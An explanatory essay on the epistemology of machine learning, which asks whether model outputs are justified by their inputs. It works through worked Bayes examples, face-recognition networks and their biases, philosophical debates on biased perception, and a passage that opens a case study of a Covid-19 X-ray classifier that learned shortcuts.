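# Are the Outputs of Trained Models Justified by Their Inputs?

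## What it means for an input to support an output

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. It takes an input, such as a chest X-ray or a typed question, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or an answer. Whether the input justifies the output is a question for both machine learning and epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and the justification of beliefs. Engineers usually approach it by measuring accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, which does not show why they are right. A model can be right for reasons unrelated to what its builders wanted it to detect, and it can stop being right when people use it on a population unlike the one in its training data.

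### How training works

A supervised classifier sorts inputs into categories that people have chosen beforehand. It is trained on inputs paired with labels that count as the right answers. An image enters the program as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each category. The program computes the output from the input using weights, adjustable numbers that run into the millions in image networks. During training, it computes an output for a labelled example, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next example. In *Seeking Safety in Knowledge*, a 2023 lecture on face recognition, the philosopher Nagel gives a common measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the error is about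 0.1 if the correct label received 90% and about 2.3 if it received 10%, so confident mistakes move the weights most.

This procedure doesn't specify which features of the image the network should use. Nagel explains that the updates increase the network's reliance on whatever features lead to correct identification during training. Some of these features may be spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that the link holds in the training data but not reliably where the model is used. Developers test the model on examples they held back from training, but this check works only to the extent that those examples resemble the later ones. *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine*, an essay comparing human and machine beliefs, identifies this assumed resemblance as the condition for any guarantee of a model's accuracy.

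A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the input and runs the model again, building an answer one token at a time. The first and longest phase of training needs no human labels, because the next token of an existing text serves as the right answer. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which turns it from a text predictor into a model that responds to questions.

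An X-ray given to a diagnostic model contains evidence about the patient, but the question "What is the capital of Italy?" gives a language model no evidence that the answer is Rome and not Milan. Any support for that answer comes from the training text and reaches the output through the model's weights. Researchers call knowledge stored in the weights parametric memory. If the user pastes in an encyclopedia article on Italy, the input does contain evidence, though the answer may not come from it.

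### Support, dependence and safety

Suppose a classifier returns "sick" for the X-ray of a patient who is sick. The output is true, but three questions remain. Does the input support the output, meaning that it makes the output more likely to be true in the population where the model is used? Does the output depend on that support, so that changing the supporting feature would change the output? Would the same method give correct outputs in closely similar cases?

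Whether an input supports an output is a fact about the world. A researcher can establish it without running the model, by counting how many patients with a certain shadow on the lung have the disease. Dependence is about how the model works, so a programmer who knows no medicine can establish it by altering the shadow and seeing whether the output changes. In this report, an output is *grounded* when its input supports it and it depends on what supports it.

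*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates a descriptive verdict, about which features a model relies on, from a justificatory one, about whether its predictions track the phenomenon. The paper argues that no combination of the two shows that those features correspond to anything in the phenomenon. For example, a classifier might predict a disease well and rely heavily on one patch of the image, even though that patch is useful because of something about the hospital. A separate test is needed to establish whether the feature that drives the output also supports it.

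"Grounding" has other meanings in neighbouring fields. The symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, concerns how words or symbols come to be connected to what they stand for. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models inherit a version of this problem, because regularities in text shape their outputs without causal contact with what the text describes. He uses "grounded" for explanations whose stated causes match observable changes. In computer vision, grounding a phrase usually means locating the object it describes in an image, for instance by drawing a box round "the red cup". A model could draw the box correctly and still answer a question about the cup from patterns learned in training rather than from the image.

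### Bayes' rule and a skewed prior

Support comes in degrees, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the degree. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient is sick and E the evidence, a particular sign on the X-ray. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability that the patient is sick before anyone has looked at the X-ray, and P(H | E) is that probability once the sign is known to be there.

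Suppose the sign is present in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A team trains a classifier on data in which half the patients are sick, then uses it in a clinic where 2% are sick. For every 1,000 patients, the numbers are as follows.

| | Training data, 50% sick | Clinic, 2% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with the sign | 450 | 18 |
| Healthy, with the sign | 50 | 98 |
| Share of those with the sign who are sick | 90% | about 16% |

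The classifier assigns a 90% probability of "sick" to images with the sign, both in the training data and in the clinic. It learns this value because nine in ten training images with the sign are labelled "sick". If the model gives such images a probability q, its average error on them is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.9. That probability is correct for the training data but far too high for the clinic, even though nobody mislabelled an image and the model uses the right feature.

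The error is easier to see in odds. The sign is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy, so it multiplies the odds of sickness by nine wherever it appears. The odds go from 1:1 to 9:1 in the training data, and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the clinic. The evidence is equally strong in both places, so the whole discrepancy comes from the starting odds. A model's prior, in this sense, is the set of probabilities it starts with before processing a particular input, and its training data and design determine them.

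In the clinic, the input supports "sick" because it raises the probability from 2% to about 16%, and the output depends on the sign. The output is therefore grounded, but it is stronger than the evidence justifies, because a patient with the sign is still far more likely to be healthy. Anyone who knows both priors can correct the figure by replacing the training odds with the clinic's, provided the sign is as common among the sick in the clinic as in the training data, and likewise among the healthy. For a photograph of a street or a question about history, the prior is seldom known.

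The mismatch is also a failure of calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which studies how evidence affects the confidence of language models, treats this match as a norm for degrees of belief. The classifier above is calibrated on its training population but badly miscalibrated in the clinic. Calibration alone shows little, however, since a program that returned "2%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated in the clinic without ever using the X-ray.

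Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an input supports an output. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, remarks that if only 2% of patients have a disease, any model that rarely detects it will reliably produce true beliefs, however little its outputs have to do with the disease. In the clinic, a program that ignored the X-ray and always returned "healthy" would be right 98% of the time, while a classifier that returned "sick" whenever the sign appeared would be right only 90% of the time.

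### Reliabilism, evidentialism, basing and safety

Epistemologists have long argued over what makes a belief justified, and four of their ideas bear on these cases.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set out the view in 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) summarises it, ordinary perception and good reasoning confer justification because most of the beliefs they produce are true, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. The required share of true beliefs is vague, though well above half. The view suits machine learning because accuracy looks like a direct measurement of reliability. A well-known difficulty, which Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) pressed early, is that every belief results from a process that fits many descriptions, and these differ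 in reliability. When a doctor in the clinic accepts the verdict "sick", the process can be described as "applying this classifier to X-rays" with a 50% cut-off, which is right 90% of the time, or as "accepting the verdict 'sick' from this classifier", which is right about 16% of the time. Reliabilism alone does not settle which description counts.

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Feldman and Conee extend this to disbelief and suspended judgement. For example, we should suspend judgement about whether the number of ducks in existence is odd or even, since our evidence makes both equally likely. On the evidentialist view, two people with exactly the same evidence are justified in believing exactly the same things (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Evidence"). A doctor who sees the sign and knows the figures for the clinic should therefore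 be about 16% confident. The view is harder to apply to the classifier, because it is unclear what counts as its evidence. If the image is its only evidence, no particular probability fits, since Bayes' rule gives no result without a prior. If the training data count as well, 90% fits the evidence perfectly, and an evidentialist would have to defend a verdict that is wrong more than five times in six.

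Two thought experiments show where the views differ. In the first, Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, has a perfectly reliable faculty for knowing where the US President is, but no evidence that he has it. The faculty leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to imply that this belief is justified, but most people feel that it is not. In the second, a demon gives people experiences just like ours, but all of them are false. Their perception is unreliable, but they have the same evidence as we do, and their beliefs seem just as reasonable. *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* compares the demon's world to a deployment that differs from the training data, and follows those reliabilists who reply that reliability is always relative to a domain. That reply seems right for models, but it means that "this model is reliable" is an incomplete claim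 until someone names the population it applies to.

Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. Feldman and Conee discuss Alfred, who has good evidence for a proposition but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. They call his belief justified, since it fits his evidence, but not well-founded, since he did not use that evidence. Philosophers disagree about what using evidence involves. The usual answer is that the reason causes the belief, but causing a belief is not enough to be a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example of Alvin Plantinga's in which seeing Sylvia startles me, I spill tea on my leg, and I come to believe that my leg hurts. Seeing her caused the belief but was not my reason for it. Kevin McCain proposes, roughly, that the reasons must be direct causes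 of the belief, such that intervening on them would change it, and that they must be enough to sustain it when the other direct causes are removed.

For models, the counterpart of basing is the output's dependence on a feature of the input. McCain's account suggests testing this both by changing the feature while keeping everything else the same and by keeping the feature while changing everything else. The first test can mislead if two features are each enough for the output, because removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Inspecting the computation can also mislead. Vandenburgh imagines a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z exceeds 0.5. When x and y are both 1, an explanation of the output would reasonably list y as a factor, since y raised z from 1 to 1.3. But changing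 y never changes the report, which is always correct.

Safety addresses luck. A judgement is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, or in the wording of the philosopher Ernest Sosa that Nagel quotes, "you would so believe only if your belief were true". The standard illustration is a stopped clock, which Cambridge University Press' *knowing what knowing is* (2018) traces to Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* of 1948. Someone glances at a clock that shows 8:14, unaware that it has stopped, and the time happens to be 8:14. In Vandenburgh's analysis the belief is true and even justified, since clock readings are good evidence of the time, but it is not knowledge. The same glance one minute later would have produced the same belief, which would then have been false, so it is not safe. In the terms used for models, the belief depends on the dial, but a stopped dial does not support any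 particular time.

The hard part of the definition is deciding which cases count as close. Vandenburgh points out that distance between images is a poor guide, because moving a patient a few centimetres to one side might change nearly every pixel while changing almost nothing in the world. The surroundings also matter. In a case from Goldman, a driver passes through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. He correctly judges that it is a barn, and he relies on the right feature, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. Likewise, when the clinic's classifier returns "sick" for a sick patient, the output is true, the sign supports it and the output depends on the sign. The output is still unsafe, because most patients who show the same sign in that clinic are healthy.

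### The model and its user

So far, this report has used "justified" to describe both outputs and people. We can ask whether the X-ray justifies the model's output, or whether the doctor is justified in believing that output. Vandenburgh treats the output as evidence for its user, comparable to a thermometer reading or another person's testimony. Durán (2025) also focuses on the user. In *Beyond transparency*, he holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, a position he calls computational reliabilism.

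Whether an input supports an output is a separate question from whether a user is justified in believing that output. A doctor who has seen excellent test results and has no cause for doubt may well be justified, at least by evidentialist standards, in believing an output that rests on a spurious correlation. She is like the person looking at the stopped clock. By the same standards, a user who knows nothing of a model's record and simply accepts its outputs is not justified in believing them, even if they are thoroughly grounded in the inputs. He is like Norman, except that the faculty he relies on is a model on his computer.

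Durán illustrates how much the user needs to know with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán argues that this score doesn't justify anyone in believing, from a person's facial traits, that the person is a criminal, partly because developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. A simpler objection follows from Bayes' rule. About two in five of the photographs showed someone convicted or wanted, a far higher proportion than in almost any crowd, so even if the network had found a real difference, most of the people it flagged in the street would be innocent.

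Whether justification is enough for trust is a separate dispute. Vandenburgh thinks it is not. He holds that trusting a model means believing its outputs without further inquiry and acting on them, which requires being in a position to know that they are correct. He compares a lawsuit over a bus crash in a city where one company runs 80% of the buses. Given that share, the company is probably responsible, but a court would want a witness before making it pay damages. Reliabilists can answer that relying on the wrong features matters only to the extent that it causes errors in practice. This answer is more persuasive to someone planning a screening programme, who cares about the total number of mistakes, than to a patient who asks why the model flagged her.

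Questions about support, dependence and safety don't require a model to have beliefs. Support relates inputs to the world, and dependence relates inputs to outputs. Philosophers define safety for beliefs, but it also applies to outputs if we ask whether the model would return the same output in a similar case where it was false. Measuring calibration requires only stated probabilities and a count of how often the outputs are correct. A model would have to have beliefs to be justified itself, or to base an answer on a reason in the full sense.

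Some writers make that claim in a weaker form. Chacón Sartori applies epistemic terms to language models literally but defines them by function, so they describe measurable properties of outputs and don't attribute inner experience. *From Evidence to Belief* uses a model's confidence in its responses as a proxy for belief. Feldman and Conee's evidentialism is harder to apply to models. They explain the difference between ordinary perception and clairvoyance partly by the conscious experiences that perception involves, which serve as the perceiver's evidence. If a classifier has no experiences, it is hard to see how the X-ray could give it evidence in this sense, even when the X-ray gives the doctor plenty.

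## Face recognition trained on broad and on skewed data

Most people can recognise a good friend at a glance, and few philosophers doubt that this is knowledge. Nagel therefore uses face recognition to examine what safety amounts to in a capacity that works, before she turns to cases of secret twins and plastic surgery. Neural networks matched people on one standard test of face recognition in the mid-2010s, so we can compare the two. Both people and networks do worse on kinds of face that were rare in their experience. This raises the question of whether an output can be at fault when the learner made good use of everything it had to learn from.

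### How DeepFace and FaceNet learned faces

Recognising faces involves telling different people apart and recognising the same person across changes of light, angle, age and expression. Nagel describes an experiment showing that the second task is harder than it sounds. Researchers printed 20 photographs of each of two blonde Dutch celebrities, shuffled the 40 cards and asked 20 British participants to sort them into one pile per person. None of them sorted the cards correctly. The median participant made between seven and eight piles, and one made sixteen, though participants rarely put the two women in the same pile. Twenty Dutch participants then sorted the same cards, and almost all of them made exactly two piles. The photographs contained enough information to sort them correctly, but only people who already knew how these two faces vary could use it.

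Engineers first tried to specify which measurements of a face matter. One such program used some 100,000 relationships among 27 facial landmarks but still fell short of human performance. Facebook's researchers trained DeepFace, published in 2014, on photographs instead of giving it a list of measurements. They used 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people, each with 800 to 1,200 posted pictures, and kept the most recent 5% for testing. Software cropped each face and turned it to the front. A network with nine layers and 120 million adjustable parameters then gave each of the 4,030 people a probability of being the person shown, and training raised the probability of the right one.

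A network with far more parameters than photographs could memorise the answers. In Nagel's toy example, all the training photographs of Robert Redford, and no others, happen to share a colour combination in two particular pixels. A network that relied on those pixels would do well in training but fail on new photographs, and anyone could make it identify another man as Redford by painting the two pixels into his picture. DeepFace's designers discouraged this with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in one layer at each training step. Units then can't depend on particular other units, so training tends to favour more robust patterns over coincidences that need a precise combination of units. Dropout doesn't prevent the network from learning a pattern that is robust in the training data but absent elsewhere, or make up for faces missing from the data.

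To test DeepFace on people who were not in its training data, the researchers removed the layer that identified the 4,030 people who were, and used the rest of the network to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. On Labelled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs, it was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 97.5% for humans. On stills from YouTube videos, which are harder, it was right 91.4% of the time, while earlier systems had scored below 80%.

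Google's FaceNet, which followed in 2015, dispensed with names altogether. Its output is a list of 128 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point in an abstract "face space". Its designers trained it on 200 million images of 8 million people, with the aim that photographs of one person should land close together and photographs of different people far apart. They used a measure of error called the triplet loss, which works on three images at a time:

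1. The program picks an anchor image of some person, a positive image (another photograph of the same person) and a negative image (a photograph of someone else).
2. The network turns each of the three into a point, using the same weights for all of them.
3. The program compares the distance from anchor to positive with the distance from anchor to negative.
4. If the positive isn't closer by at least a set margin, the program adjusts the weights so as to pull the anchor and the positive together and push the negative away.

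In the usual notation, where f(x) is the point for image x and m is the margin, the loss for one triplet is

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + m\right)$$

Suppose the margin is 0.2, the squared distance to the positive is 0.9 and the squared distance to the negative is 0.7. The loss is then 0.4, so training adjusts the weights. If later training brings the squared distances to 0.5 and 0.8, the second term inside the brackets is negative, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the weights. Training therefore needs challenging triplets, such as one that pairs a dim profile and a bright portrait of the same woman and uses a bright portrait of someone who resembles her as the negative.

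FaceNet judged pairs from Labelled Faces in the Wild correctly 99.63% of the time, well above the human figure.

### Safety inside a zone and near its border

If training succeeds, face space divides into zones, one for each known person. Every point in a person's zone is closer to that person's photographs than to anyone else's. Nagel argues that this can make a judgement safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. If a new photograph of a friend falls well inside her zone, a slightly different one, with her head turned further or the light dimmer, would also have fallen there and received the same correct name.

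Near a border, an identification can be correct without being safe. Halfway through training, when the zones are still blurred, the network may place a photograph just on the correct side, so that a small change would have produced another person's name. Nagel compares this to recognising a minor celebrity, whom you may know in a clear frontal picture but fail to pick out reliably in a dim side view. That weakness doesn't undermine your knowledge in the clear view. Likewise, neither of two indistinguishable twins can be safely identified by face, but people in other parts of the space remain as recognisable as before. If the world suddenly filled with latex masks, the whole capacity would be ruined, but the mere possibility of this doesn't make today's judgements unsafe.

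The geometry explains well why some correct outputs are luckier than others, but it assumes that small changes in the world produce small movements in face space. Nagel concedes in a note that this assumption can fail. Some changes that people would not notice are large for an image classifier, and she leaves these "adversarial examples" aside. Whether they make ordinary identifications unsafe depends on how easily they could occur. Lighting and camera noise may seldom produce them, but they are no longer a remote possibility at a border crossing where someone is trying to pass as another traveller.

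Another gap is that the zones represent only people already in the system, yet together they fill the whole space, so a program that always picks the nearest person will match every stranger to somebody. Designers therefore have the program declare a match only if two points lie within a threshold distance. Some strangers will still fall within the threshold, and their number grows with the size of the search. Suppose FaceNet's 0.37% error rate also held for random pairs of strangers. A search that compared one photograph with 10,000 strangers would then return about 37 false matches, and at most one true match if the right person were also in the database. Designers can tighten the threshold for large searches, but the program will then miss more true matches. As with the X-ray classifier in the clinic, a user can infer little about a particular output from a test score without knowing the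 starting odds.

### What skewed data does to face space

Face recognition networks work by what the neuroscientist Uri Hasson and his colleagues call direct fit. They are trained on a dense sample of a wide range of faces and do well on faces that fall between those in the sample, but they have no general law of faces that would let them do well far outside it. Their performance therefore depends on which faces they were trained on. Nagel reports that networks are worse at verification, which is judging whether two photographs show the same person, for ethnicities under-represented in their training data.

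People show the same pattern. They are generally more accurate with faces of their own ethnicity, and they improve with other faces as they see more of them. According to iCog, a blog on the philosophy and science of the mind, infants gradually lose the ability to recognise faces of less familiar races over their first nine months, and adults are also worse at reading emotions from such faces. On one explanation, exposure stretches the region of face space that a person uses most, which leaves more distance between the faces in it, while faces elsewhere remain crowded together. Exposure isn't the only factor. According to Nagel, people also get better at recognising members of a group when they need to keep track of individuals, not just of who belongs to the group.

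The triplet loss may explain why a network's space would become crowded in the same way. Suppose one person in 50 in the training set belongs to group B, everyone else belongs to group A, and the program draws triplets at random. The anchor and the negative both come from group A in about 96% of triplets, and both come from group B in only one triplet in 2,500. The network is therefore rarely trained to separate two members of group B. Choosing hard triplets instead would reduce the problem, but the training set would still contain few members of group B to learn from.

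A single threshold turns this crowding into unequal errors. The following figures are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different people that the program wrongly matches | 0.1% | 2% |
| Pairs of photographs of one person that it correctly matches | 95% | 95% |
| Factor by which a match multiplies the odds that it is the same person | 950 | 47.5 |

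If 95% of the stranger pairs in a test come from group A, the overall rate of false matches is about 0.2%, which looks excellent even though the rate is twenty times higher for group B than for group A. Suppose the odds that a suspect is the person on a security video are 1 to 1,000 before any comparison. A match raises the probability to about 49% if both faces belong to group A, but to less than 5% if they belong to group B.

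In the clinic, the sign on the X-ray was equally strong evidence everywhere, and only the starting odds differed. Here the evidence itself is weaker for one group. The output is grounded for both groups, since it depends on the faces and a match makes it more likely that they show the same person, but the system reports "match" for both despite very different degrees of support. Outputs are also less safe in a crowded region, because more points lie close to a border.

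iCog describes the human version of this concealment. The visual system doesn't signal that it has extracted less from one face than from another, so people reason as though they had read both equally well. Someone who can't make out a stranger's emotion may conclude that he feels little, or fill the gap with a stereotype. The post compares the visual system to a report writer whose reports on White people are detailed and whose reports on Black people are sparse. We would call such a writer biased, even if every sentence in the sparse reports were true. For a network, the remedy for concealment is fairly simple, since a tester can count errors separately for each group and tell users the result. Nobody can do this for a passer-by's glance.

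### Siegel on hijacked experience

When a person's history distorts how a face looks to her, error rates don't show whether the experience itself is at fault or only the belief she forms from it. Siegel (2018) argues in *The Rationality of Perception* that perceptual experiences can themselves be rational or irrational. She calls the property that gives an experience its rational standing "epistemic charge". On the traditional view, experiences can justify beliefs but can't be rational or irrational, any more than a headache can, so only the belief can be at fault.

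Siegel's main example is Jill, who fears that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, the fear affects her visual experience so that his face looks angry, and she can conclude that he is angry just by believing her eyes. Siegel calls an experience hijacked when the process that produced it gave too much weight to a prior outlook and too little to the perceptual input. She argues first that hijacking reduces an experience's power to justify beliefs. In *Replies to Begby, Ghijsen, and Samoilova*, she illustrates how much power an experience normally has with someone who fears running out of mustard, opens the fridge and sees a jar. The experience gives him good reason to drop the fear, whereas Jill's experience gives her much less reason to keep her fear. Siegel then explains the loss by treating the hijacked experience as the conclusion of a bad inference, which inherits the inference's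 faults just as a belief would.

The traditional reply is that we have no part in our experiences, which simply happen to us. Siegel, in *Epistemic Charge*, answers that many beliefs also just happen to us. We can come to believe that it is time for lunch without noticing any reasoning, and other people can still criticise the belief. She also points out that the question matters in American law, where a defendant who pleads self-defence must have reasonably believed that he was in danger. Suppose an unconscious racist presumption makes the object in a man's hand look to the defendant like a gun, and he attacks the man. His belief may count as reasonable if his experience is beyond criticism, but if the experience is itself badly founded, a reasonable person in his position would not have had it.

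How often this happens is uncertain. Siegel cites experiments in which presumptions about race seem to influence what people take themselves to see, but says these experiments don't establish an effect on experience itself. Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in *Bias in perceptual learning*, likewise note that the participants' judgement or attention might have been biased after or apart from perception. The philosophical dispute doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what would follow if such experiences occurred.

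The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that experiences can be rational or irrational but thinks that hijacking is rare. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its inputs, so every experience mixes prior expectations with sensory signals. If you expect your cat in the garden and see a vague shape in the fog, it may look like your cat even when it is something else. This is not a fault as long as you correct yourself when you hear the animal roar. Clark judges the whole system by whether it stays open to correction over time, and Jill's may well do so.

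Siegel replies that a belief can be open to correction without being well supported. A silly theory about why the guests left a party is badly supported even if its author will give it up tomorrow. She also denies that Jill is like the person in the fog. Fog makes the signal noisy, which may justify relying on expectations, but Jill sees Jack's face clearly. Even if Jill's suspicion is reasonable, she can go wrong by treating a clear signal as noise or by overestimating how likely that signal would be if Jack were angry.

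To illustrate the second error, suppose Jill's prior probability that Jack is angry is 50%, and a blank face like his appears on 10% of angry people and 60% of calm ones. By Bayes' rule, she should then be about 14% confident that he is angry. If her visual system instead works as though 90% of angry people had such faces, she will be 60% confident. Her prior is reasonable and the calculation is correct, but the 90% input is badly wrong. If her visual system treated the face as pure noise, her confidence would stay at 50%.

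Chudnoff, in *Experience and Epistemic Structure*, agrees that Jill's experience doesn't justify her belief but denies that the experience's history explains why. He distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, Jack looks angry to Jill even though his eyes and mouth still look level. In the other, her fear also makes his eyes look slanted and his mouth look turned down. Chudnoff says that in the first version Jill's experience makes her feel aware of the shape of Jack's features but not of his anger, since anger is a mental state and nobody can see a mental state. The experience therefore gives her no immediate justification for believing that he is angry, whatever caused it. In the second version, Chudnoff thinks the belief may be justified after all. Siegel's account has the advantage of treating both versions as suspect, since the same fear distorts both. Chudnoff's avoids making Jill's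 justification depend on causes she can't detect.

A network can show the structure that Siegel calls hijacking, because that structure concerns how much a prior and the input each contribute to an output. If a company trains an emotion classifier on film stills in which men of one ethnic group usually play villains, the classifier might return "angry" for a neutral face from that group. A tester could detect this by changing the features that mark the group while keeping the expression fixed. If the label changes, it depends on something other than the expression. Siegel also warns against counting evidence twice. A person does this if her visual system strengthens an expectation in response to a signal and she then strengthens it again because of the resulting experience. A developer does something similar if he adds the classifier's own outputs to its next training set as though they were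 fresh labels.

The charge of irrationality is harder to apply to a classifier, because Siegel directs it at the person who has the badly founded experience, and a classifier may not be capable of rationality. Its user didn't draw the bad inference either, so he is more like someone who trusts a misinformed witness. Clark's standard of openness to correction is easier to apply, but we would be applying it to the people who monitor and retrain the network, since the weights usually stay fixed after deployment.

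Chudnoff's account transfers least well to a network, because it rests on what an experience feels like. Some philosophers tie perceptual justification less closely to feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification*, they separate the way things seem from visual sensation and allow that a subject without any visual consciousness could have the same seeming. Berit Brogaard disagrees that the two can be so separate. If the first group is right, a lack of consciousness would not by itself prevent a network from having something like a perceptual seeming.

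### Munton on capped perceptual skill

Jill's visual system misuses its evidence, but Jessie Munton considers a case in which the visual system uses its evidence well and the result is still prejudiced. The light that reaches the eye is never enough to determine what is out there, so vision also has to rely on stored expectations. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) gives the standard example, in which we see shaded discs on a page as bumps or hollows because our visual system assumes that light comes from above. Experience updates some of these expectations. *Perceptual Skill And Social Structure* (Munton 2019) argues that our visual experiences could therefore be racially biased simply because vision has accurately encoded regularities in our surroundings.

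A hypothetical hospital has for decades hired most of its doctors from one ethnic group and most of its porters from another. A regular visitor sees a man from the second group at the end of a corridor, wearing clothes that would suit either job, and he looks to her like a porter. He is one of the hospital's few doctors from that group. She has no hostile attitude, and her visual system has learned the pattern correctly.

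Munton holds that such beliefs can satisfy both evidentialist and reliabilist standards. In the example, the visitor's belief fits her evidence, which includes how the man looks and everything she has observed in the hospital. The process that produced the belief yields mostly true beliefs in that building, so it meets the reliabilist standard too. Both views allow justified beliefs to be false, so an error in a single case doesn't show that the belief was unjustified.

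Munton argues that to find the flaw, we have to look at the social structure around the individual as well as her response to information. Unjust structures "gerrymander" the regularities that people meet, as politicians redraw districts to sway an election, and so they select the expectations that vision draws on. Munton says social structures can in this way limit how skilled a perceiver can become. In the hospital, discriminatory hiring has left the visitor with almost no doctors from the second group to learn from, so she can't become skilled at recognising them, however good her visual system is at learning.

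In a later chapter, *Bias in a Biased System*, she asks what distinguishes prejudicial bias from the harmless kind that any visual system needs. She examines how differently people recognise faces of their own and other races, as well as experiments with a first-person shooter game, and concludes that standard epistemic criteria can't separate the two kinds of bias. She proposes judging vision as a skill, on several dimensions and relative to goals that may compete. The visitor's expectations help her make quick guesses about strangers, but they fail if her goal is to find a doctor, whoever that may be.

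A reliabilist has a better answer to part of this than Munton's summary suggests. Every process fits many descriptions, and under the description "recognising faces of other races" the process is less reliable, so a reliabilist can fault the blurred recognition of unfamiliar faces. An evidentialist can add that someone who knows of this weakness has evidence against trusting her eyes and should lower her confidence. Neither answer helps much with the hospital, where the visitor's guess is usually right even under the narrow description "taking men from this group for porters", and telling her the true proportions would only confirm it. A reliabilist could fault her guess under the still narrower description "taking doctors from this group for porters", which is never right, but only by including the mistake in the description, and any false belief could be condemned in the same way.

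Ransom and Goldstone instead object that bias is always relative to a standard and an environment, so perceptual learning can be morally biased without being epistemically biased. In their example, a racist immigration policy keeps people of some races out of a country. What residents learn about faces may match the country's population perfectly and still be morally biased, relative to what the country would look like under a just policy. On this view, the visitor's perception has no epistemic flaw for Munton to explain, only an unjust cause and harmful effects. Munton can answer that an inability to recognise some doctors is itself a shortcoming in perception. That answer is strong where people miss plainly visible information, as with unfamiliar faces, but weaker in the corridor, where the man's clothes don't show what he does.

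In *Racist perception*, Scott (2026) argues that a perception is racist only if it manifests the perceiver's racism, so people fooled by a projected illusion of a gun in a Black man's hand would be no more racist for seeing it. Perception tuned by exposure alone is an edge case for him, and would be racist only if a tendency that represents nothing about race could count as a racist attitude. So the visitor's experience might be prejudiced in Munton's sense without being racist in Scott's.

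Munton's argument applies to networks more easily than Siegel's because it places the fault outside the learner. It requires a system that learns regularities and a society that selects them, and a network and its training data fit that description. DeepFace was trained on 4,030 people, each with some 800 or more posted photographs. Choosing them required no prejudice, but it left out people who seldom appeared online. Johnson's account of bias supports the comparison. She defines a bias by its function, which is to lead from inconclusive evidence to a definite conclusion. An evaluator who believes that women are bad at mathematics, another who merely associates women with being bad at it, and a program trained on past admissions can therefore all share one bias. Thomas Kelly, whose rival theory she discusses, reserves the word for systematic departures from a genuine norm, so on his theory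 we would have to say which norm the program violates before calling it biased.

Skill is also a natural standard for a network, but it has to be measured against the users' goals, since the network has none of its own. A network that correctly identifies 99% of a country's population may serve a company that wants to sort holiday photographs but be useless for finding a missing child from a small minority. Unlike the hospital visitor, a developer can lift the cap without changing society, by collecting more faces from the minority.

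A sample that mirrors the population won't make the outputs equally reliable for every group. If a group makes up 2% of a country, a representative training set contains 49 other people for every member of the group, and the network will have had little training in telling its members apart. The developer has to over-sample the group, which makes the data less representative but the outputs more equally reliable. Over-sampling may still fail for a program that guesses people's occupations from photographs. Extra photographs of the hospital's porters would reinforce the same pattern, and there are few doctors from the second group to photograph until the hospital hires more.

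## A Covid-19 X-ray classifier that relied on the source of the image

In early 2020, many hospitals had too few laboratory tests for Covid-19, and several research teams published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a network of this kind and found that most of its success came from features unrelated to the disease, many of which reflected where an image came from. The network had learned a pattern that existed only because of how people had assembled the data, whereas the hospital visitor who mistook a doctor for a porter had learned a real pattern in her surroundings.

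### Where the images came from

To reproduce the published networks, the team combined two public collections. The positive images came from GitHub-COVID, whose curators had gathered X-rays from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from ChestX-ray14, which holds X-rays from a single American hospital. The team built a second dataset from two Spanish collections. They expected less confounding in this dataset, because the same research team had published both collections and the images came from one region.

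| Dataset | Covid-19 status | Collection | X-rays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Positive | GitHub-COVID | 408 | 262 |
| I | Negative | ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| II | Positive | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,015 |
| II | Negative | PadChest | 96,270 | 63,939 |

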